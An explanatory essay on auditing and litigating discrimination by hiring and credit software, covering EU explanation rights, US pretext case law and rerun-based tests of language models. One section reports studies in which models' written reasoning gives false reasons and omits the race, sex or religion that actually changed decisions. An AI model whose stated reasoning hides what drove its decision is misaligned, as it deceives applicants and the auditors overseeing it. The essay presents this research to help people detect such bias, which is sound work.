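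The week before the final ruling, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published its own test and concluded that Proctorio detected Black faces worst of all. Proctorio objected that none of the images came from a webcam, as PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023) reports. The objection is reasonable, but Proctorio was best placed to run the test properly, and it had refused to show RTL the independent audit that it said cleared the software.

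The university could easily have run a more direct test. It could have put several students with different skin tones in front of the same webcam, in the same room, with and without glasses and with the lamp on and off, and counted how often the software found each face. That would have tested whether skin color made a difference under the same conditions. The login data only showed whether one student had more trouble than her classmates, and the institute accepted that evidence. A defender of the ruling could reply that the student had complained about her own exams, and that the university had to answer for those and not for the software in general.

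### Rights to an explanation

A European applicant can also ask for an explanation before she has any evidence of discrimination. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Algorithmic discrimination* (Kelly-Lyth, 2025) lists this right as one of two routes to transparency. Lawyers argued for years about whether "meaningful information" meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system.

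The Court of Justice settled most of that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

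That suggestion is close to a paired-input test that the deployer runs on request. It might not help Ana, though, because the warehouse company could truthfully tell her that she would have advanced with a forklift license and leave out that she would also have advanced as a man. She should therefore ask about specific entries. If the system uses her recorded sex, she can ask what happens when only that entry changes, but if it uses a learned proxy for sex, she may not know which entry to ask about.

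The GDPR right also covers only decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, so an employer may argue that a recruiter made the final choice. The court limited that argument in *SCHUFA* (2023), holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human made the decision. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects them, the system is on the Act's high-risk list, and other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The list includes software for hiring and for scoring consumers' credit. Parviainen reads the right as requiring enough detail for an applicant to bring a discrimination claim, since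 the Act's preamble says the explanation should help people exercise their rights.

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed the duties for listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so an applicant might argue that her right still began in August 2026. But that right depends on the system being classed as high-risk, and the rules for that classification were also postponed. Until a court decides otherwise, she would be safer relying on the GDPR.

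### When an audit should require an explanation

An auditor doesn't have to meet a court's threshold before asking a deployer to explain a decision. Asking takes little effort, and an innocent deployer with decent records can usually answer. But if she asks about every rejection, the answers will become a formality, so she needs a rule for choosing which rejections to ask about.

The deployer should have to explain the decision if a single file fails but passes when only the protected trait is changed. With a language model, the difference should hold up over repeated runs. An applicant like Eva, who lost out to men with weaker records on the company's own criteria, should also get an explanation. If the auditor can't rerun the system or see individual files, she can follow *Danfoss* and require an explanation when a large group of women scores lower on average than men with similar qualifications.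 Published research on similar software is enough when the person has also had the trouble that the research predicts, as Pocornie had. It is not enough to show only that a woman was rejected and a man succeeded, as in *Efobi*.

If the deployer refuses to produce its logs, an auditor can be stricter than the court in *Meister* and treat the refusal as enough to require an explanation whenever the applicant met the stated requirements. The deployer can avoid this by opening its records.

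She should accept an answer only if it explains how the criteria applied to this file and someone else can reproduce it from the log. "Ranked 412th" doesn't explain how the criteria applied, and no one else can reproduce Proctorio's confidential audit. If the answer relies on a comparison with other people, she should check whether the applicant had already worked around the problem, for example by switching on a lamp.

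When the deployer has no acceptable explanation for a decision, the auditor should report it as unexplained, not discriminatory, because an opaque model can reject a woman for a reason that has nothing to do with her sex. The auditor should still recommend that the deployer stop using the system for such decisions until it can explain them, particularly if it hires in Britain or the EU, where it may have to prove to a tribunal the reasons it could not give the auditor.

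## Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation can apply the criteria to a file in a way anyone can check and still not give the real reason. If the warehouse company says it rejected a woman because she had no safety certificate, anyone can easily confirm that she had none, but it is harder to find out whether having one would have helped her. At the third step of the *McDonnell Douglas* method, the claimant has to show that the employer's reason is a pretext, usually without being able to rerun the decision.

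### What courts look for

Roger Reeves was 57 and had worked for 40 years at Sanderson Plumbing Products, a maker of toilet seats, when the company fired him in 1995. It said that he had kept inaccurate attendance records for the workers he supervised. His evidence, set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc* (2000), included most of the signs of pretext that courts look for:

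- **The reason was untrue.** Most of the alleged errors were entries showing that workers had arrived at 7 a.m. for a 7 a.m. shift. The time clock often failed to read their cards, so Reeves checked that they were at their stations and wrote in the time himself.
- **The explanation changed.** On the day of the dismissal, a director named Powe Chesnut blamed Reeves for not reporting one worker's absence on two days, when Reeves himself had been in the hospital. At trial, the company's president said Reeves had falsified records on purpose, but the company offered evidence only that they were inaccurate.
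- **The company departed from its usual practice.** According to Reeves, when it had overpaid workers before, it had simply corrected their next paychecks.
- **It treated a comparable person better.** A supervisor in his thirties had nearly the same productivity, but the company investigated only Reeves's production line and put only Reeves on probation.

Chesnut had also told Reeves he was so old that he "must have come over on the Mayflower".

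A reason can also be true and still be a pretext. In an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, recognizes three ways to show pretext. A plaintiff can show that the reason had no basis in fact, that it did not actually motivate the employer, or that it was not enough to motivate the employer. The woman's safety certificate was in fact missing, so she would have to use one of the other two.

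### What a false reason proves

Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a halfway house in Missouri, had a good record until new managers arrived in 1984. Within months they had suspended, demoted and fired him. The trial judge did not believe their reasons. Hicks was the only supervisor they had disciplined for his subordinates' violations, they had overlooked worse conduct by his colleagues, and his boss had provoked the quarrel they fired him for. The judge still ruled against Hicks because he had proved a "crusade" to get rid of him but had not proved that its motive was racial rather than personal.

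In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court rejected, by five votes to four, the appeals court's view that Hicks should win automatically once he had disproved every reason his employer gave. A judge or jury that disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but does not have to, because a false explanation does not by itself violate Title VII.

Several appeals courts then required separate evidence of discrimination in addition to proof that the employer's stated reason was false. One of them overturned a jury verdict for an employee named Reeves. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that a prima facie case and enough evidence to reject the employer's reason can be enough for a jury to find discrimination.

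The Court gave two reasons for this. People often lie to hide something, so a jury may treat dishonesty about an important fact as evidence of guilt. And once the stated reason is rejected, discrimination may be the most likely explanation left, since the employer is in the best position to give the real one. The inference of discrimination is weak if the employer lied to conceal something else, and it fails if the record clearly shows another lawful reason.

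### Honest mistakes

An employer may also give a false reason because it got the facts wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Weigh ‘Honest Belief’ Rule for Bias Claims* (2020) gives the example of an employer that fires a worker for too many absences when personnel records show perfect attendance. Under the honest-belief rule, this mistake does not by itself make the reason a pretext.

Courts differ on how carefully the employer must have made its decision. The Seventh Circuit accepts any honestly held reason, even one that proves "mistaken, foolish, trivial, or baseless". The Sixth Circuit also asks whether the employer made a reasonably informed and considered decision, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Sixth Circuit Clarifies Honest Belief Standard in Age Discrimination Case*. Even this test can favor employers. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, describes a Sixth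 Circuit case in which a bank fired two women for breaking its vault access rules but only counseled three men who also broke them. The women lost because they could not show the bank's reason was a pretext.

Sandra Sperino, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Law, thinks judges often use the rule to dismiss cases despite evidence that the employer did not believe its own reason. She also sees a conflict with *Hicks* and *Reeves*, which let a jury infer discrimination when it disbelieves the employer's reason. Defenders reply that the courts could not cope if every such case went to trial. The rule seems sound, since an employer can be mistaken without being dishonest. But whether a manager sincerely believed something is a question of credibility, which *Reeves* leaves to juries.

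### How bank examiners check a lender's explanation

Bank examiners have a more practical method. In 2009 the OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve Board, OTS and NCUA issued examination procedures with an appendix that lists explanations lenders commonly give for unequal treatment and what examiners should ask for in response.

A lender may say that it approved a weakly qualified white applicant because he was already a customer. The examiner then asks for files showing that being a customer also helped Black applicants, or that not being one counted against white applicants. If the lender turned down an otherwise similar Black customer, the appearance of unequal treatment remains.

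The lender may instead say that its decisions are erratic and that the examiner happened to pick out a few unlucky applicants. It then has to show that similar applicants from the protected group received the favorable treatment about as often as everyone else. Examiners should not accept the claim without examples of such applicants.

That second check suits language models well. A deployer that blames a rejection on random variation should have to show that the variation helps and hurts both groups equally, which it can test by running the files through the model again.

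### Rerunning the file to test the reason

Suppose the warehouse company uses a language model to screen applicants for supervisor jobs. Among the applicants, 250 women and 250 men lack a safety certificate. The model rejects 200 of these women, and each written explanation cites the missing certificate.

The investigator starts by adding the missing certificate to each of the 200 files and rerunning them with nothing else changed. If an explanation lists several defects, she should first correct them all together, because correcting one may not be enough. She then removes the certificates, changes each woman's name to a man's, and runs the files again. As controls, she also needs to test the original files with each name changed to another woman's, and to rerun them with no changes at all. The unchanged rerun is needed because she chose files that the model had rejected, and a few will pass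 the second time by luck.

| Change to the 200 rejected files | Files that now advance |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Another woman's name | 6 |
| Certificate added | 12 |
| A man's name, certificate still missing | 30 |

Adding the certificate reversed 12 rejections, compared with five when the files were rerun unchanged. If no file advanced in both runs, the difference is 1.7 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Changing the name to a man's reversed 30 rejections, compared with six when it was changed to another woman's, a difference of at least four standard deviations.

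The other 188 results do not prove that the stated reason was false. A woman with no certificate and very little experience might fail for either reason alone, so adding the certificate would not change her result. If the model also gives scores, the investigator should check whether the certificate raises them. If it adds half a point on average and a man's name adds five, the certificate was at most a minor reason.

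Suppose also that four files advance with either change alone. The missing certificate is a true explanation for those four women, as the missing forklift license was for Ana, but their sex was probably also a but-for cause.

Next, she checks whether the model advanced men who also lacked the certificate. In the log, it advanced 80 of the 250 men without one and 50 of the 250 women. These men may have been better qualified in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the name change. But she can read what the model wrote about the 80 men. If it described the certificate as something they could get in a two-day course, but treated its absence as disqualifying in women, the company is not applying the requirement evenly.

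She can also repeat the request under different names and compare the reasons. An employer's changing explanations suggest that it is making them up, but a language model's wording varies between runs even when the name stays the same. If the model's output describes the missing certificate as a serious problem in 30 of 40 runs of a woman's file, but in only 12 of 40 runs of the same file under a man's name, the weight given to the defect depends on the name. She should compare these results with the explanation logged at the time of the decision. If a recruiter asks the model months later why it rejected someone, the answer is newly generated text, not a record from the time of the decision.

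The log may also show departures from procedure. If recruiters reran men's files until they passed but accepted the first result for women, the recruiters are at fault, not the model.

Changing the name is the most direct of these tests because the investigator doesn't have to rely on the weakness of the certificate explanation to infer that sex influenced the decision.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what drove the decision

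Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Experiments on hiring suggest that relying only on this text to detect bias would miss a great deal, though reading it would take much less work than rerunning thousands of files.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen real résumés under names that signaled different races and sexes. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. When the prompt also described a real company's culture or asked for only the top 10 percent of candidates, the models favored Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The researchers searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had another model review it, and found no mention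 of race or gender as a factor. For Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, changing the demographic signal reversed the decision on 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of those cases.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of search. Their program has one language model suggest factors that might affect decisions, creates paired versions of each file, and tests whether the discordant pairs lean one way. It flags a factor as an unverbalized bias if the lean is statistically significant and the reasoning cites the factor in at most 30 percent of those pairs. They tested seven models on 1,336 hiring files, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. In hiring, five of the seven models had an unverbalized preference for women, and the flagged effects were mostly between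 3 and 5 percentage points.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the ground that other strengths outweighed the same ratio. Across the 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in 12.4 percent of cases where the decision flipped.

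That last figure needs care because the researchers ran each version only once. The size and significance of the gap imply that about 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favor of minority religions and 130 against. Many of these flips probably happened by chance, and in those cases the model omitted nothing by not mentioning religion. But religion has to account for about 90 flips to produce the gap, and the reasoning cited it in only about 45 of all 350. Even if all 45 were among those 90, the model would have left out religion in about half the cases where it changed the decision.

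The seven models differed in how often they mentioned race-related factors. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one such factor in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In admissions, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background as a point in her favor, which would be close to direct evidence in a lawsuit. In lending, it wrote that background was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The program tends to count such a remark as citing the factor, so it can exclude a real bias that the model has disclaimed. An investigator should therefore rerun the file even when the model has expressly denied using the trait.

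Other studies have similar findings. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was below 0.6 in most cases, which means that one accounted for less than 36 percent of the variation in the other. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), three researchers read 257 samples of reasoning about gender and found that openly biased statements were just one of several features associated with biased answers.

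However, *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, mention biasing cues significantly more often than other models. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a related model that lacked this training, and found the same number of unverbalized biases in lending in both. The effect seems to depend on the details of the training. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75 percent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to follow the hint even when it was wrong, and usually not to mention it. Four changes to the training made the model mention the hint much more often.

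Hints are easier to study than race or sex because the researcher knows the right answer. *CRoS* (2026), for example, takes questions that a model answers correctly without a hint, adds a hint that points to a wrong answer, and counts only the cases in which the model switches to that answer. It then measures how often the model's reasoning mentions the hint's influence. An auditor can borrow this design by reading the reasoning only for files whose outcome changes when the applicant's name is changed. Results from hints may not carry over to hiring, though. Developers have no obvious reason to train a model not to mention an expert's suggestion, but they may have trained it not to comment on an applicant's race.

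Written reasoning may not affect the final answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each reasoning step influenced the answer, and found that when a small model received a hint, usually none of its steps had much effect. In such cases, a recruiter who finds the reasoning persuasive has learned little about the decision.

### What attribution tools can and cannot show

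Vendors of trained scoring models often provide another kind of explanation, a chart showing how much each entry contributed to a score. SHAP, the best-known tool for this, takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of a typical file and divides it among the entries in her file. Because an entry's effect can depend on which others have already been added, SHAP averages that effect over the orders in which the entries could be added. LIME, an older tool, makes many small changes to the file and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores.

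If a model uses sex directly, SHAP can reveal it without anyone having to guess which entry to change. But the size of the contribution depends on what counts as a typical file. Take the warehouse company's points system, which deducts five points from every woman's score:

| Files used as the comparison | Contribution of sex to Ana's score |
|---|---|
| Men only | −5 |
| Half men, half women | −2.5 |
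| Women only | 0 |

All three figures are correct, but the last shows no loss because it compares women only with other women. A company that wanted to show no disparity could choose that comparison, so an investigator should always ask which files the vendor used.

A contribution also doesn't show whether the outcome would have changed. Suppose Ana's score is 40 points for experience plus 22 for a skills test, minus five for her sex. Bea's is 30 plus 20, minus five. Ignoring the minus signs, sex makes up 7 percent of Ana's total and 9 percent of Bea's. A reviewer who started with the largest share would look at Bea first, even though the deduction changed only Ana's outcome.

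Barach found the same problem in census data. He tested two ways of ranking decisions to identify those that protected traits had changed, using a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking by the share of each decision's score that came from those traits got 0.265. Close cases are the easiest to flip, and the share doesn't reflect how close a case was. Ranking by how far the score moved when he reset the traits got 0.963. The second ranking had an advantage because the same reset defined which decisions counted as changed, but that doesn't explain why the first did worse than guessing.

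A chart of each entry's contribution to the score also cannot show why the model penalizes something. A contribution of minus five for part-time work looks the same whether part-time work predicts poor performance or only stands in for being a woman. The chart is most useful for deciding which entries to change before running the model again.

Researchers with access to a language model's internal workings can also alter those workings to test whether the model responds to race. Karvonen and Marks located the patterns of activity that distinguish Black from white applicants in one set of documents, then neutralized those patterns while the models screened different résumés. Gaps between applicants affiliated with historically Black colleges and those affiliated with mostly white ones shrank considerably. This is good evidence that the models had been responding to race and not just to the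 colleges' reputations, and no chart or written explanation had shown it. The method requires the model's parameters, so it works for open models but not for a product the deployer can only reach over the internet.

### What a model's false reason suggests

Both grounds for the inference in *Reeves* are weaker when the reason comes from a language model. A manager who invents a reason is usually hiding the real one, but a language model can produce a plausible but false reason simply because it has learned what explanations of rejections usually look like. The argument from elimination is also weaker, since the deployer may know no more than the claimant about what else could have caused the rejection.

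A false reason is weaker evidence of discrimination when the decision-maker often gives false reasons anyway, as some invented figures show. Suppose a judge puts the probability of discrimination at 30 percent before considering the explanation, and that managers give a false reason 80 percent of the time when they discriminate and 20 percent of the time when they don't. If the reason proves false, the probability of discrimination rises to 63 percent, which is enough for the claimant to win. But if a language model gives a false reason 80 percent of the time when sex affected the decision and 70 percent of the time when it did not, proving the reason false raises the probability from 30 percent to only 33 percent.

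The real cause may also be something lawful. Arcuschin and colleagues found that two of Google's Gemma models favored loan applications written in a formal tone by 3 to 4 percentage points, without citing tone in their reasoning. If such a model rejected an application for its casual tone but cited the applicant's debt, the stated reason would be false. The applicant would still be in much the same position as Melvin Hicks, who proved that his employer's reasons were false but lost his case.

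False reasons are stronger evidence of discrimination if they are more common for one group. Suppose the model rejected 170 men who lacked the certificate, and adding it reverses 51 of those rejections, or 30 percent, compared with 6 percent for women. The model's explanations are then a better guide to what would help a man than to what would help a woman. But the men may have been closer to passing, so the investigator should repeat the test on the women's files under men's names. If the certificate then helps about as often as it does for men, the women's names were part of what kept them from passing.

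### Whose honest belief counts

Suppose a woman has a safety certificate, but the language model misses it and reports that she has none. A recruiter believes the report and rejects her. Under the Seventh Circuit's rule, she probably couldn't prove pretext by showing that the reason was false, because the recruiter honestly believed it. The Sixth Circuit would also ask whether he made an informed decision. If he approved 300 rejections in an afternoon without opening a file, he would have trouble showing that he did. The Sixth Circuit's version seems better suited to software, because the Seventh Circuit's rule gives employers more protection when recruiters check less.

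The law firm Foley notes a similar complaint from employees' advocates, who say the rule can protect an employer when a supervisor lies to the decision-maker. A claimant can use *Staub* to counter this defense if the supervisor was biased, but probably not if the false report came from a model.

But the recruiter's belief shows only that he was not lying about the certificate. If a rerun shows that the same file would pass under a man's name, his belief doesn't explain the difference. The claimant then has strong evidence of causation, and the dispute moves from the recruiter's honesty to whether anyone intended the difference.

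If no person reviewed the rejection, nobody held any belief about the applicant, and the employer can say only that it believed the system was fair in general. Creel and Rynarzewska, in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, expect this to be the standard defense and think it is risky. More than eight in ten American adults worry about bias in AI hiring decisions, so jurors may not believe an employer that says it had no reason to suspect a problem. Under *Reeves*, they could then infer intentional discrimination. The risk is real, but evidence of what the employer knew would have to come from sources such as vendor warnings, applicant complaints and test results, not from jurors' general distrust of AI.

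Creel and Rynarzewska also describe a May 2026 ruling in which a federal judge rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for ending research grants because of the viewpoints they expressed. That was a constitutional case, but a court could respond the same way to an employer that blames its software.

An employer can also stop honestly believing its stated reason once it sees evidence against it. If the warehouse company has read the investigator's table and still tells women that they failed for lack of a certificate, it has good grounds to disbelieve the reason it gives, and a jury could fairly suspect it of hiding the real one.
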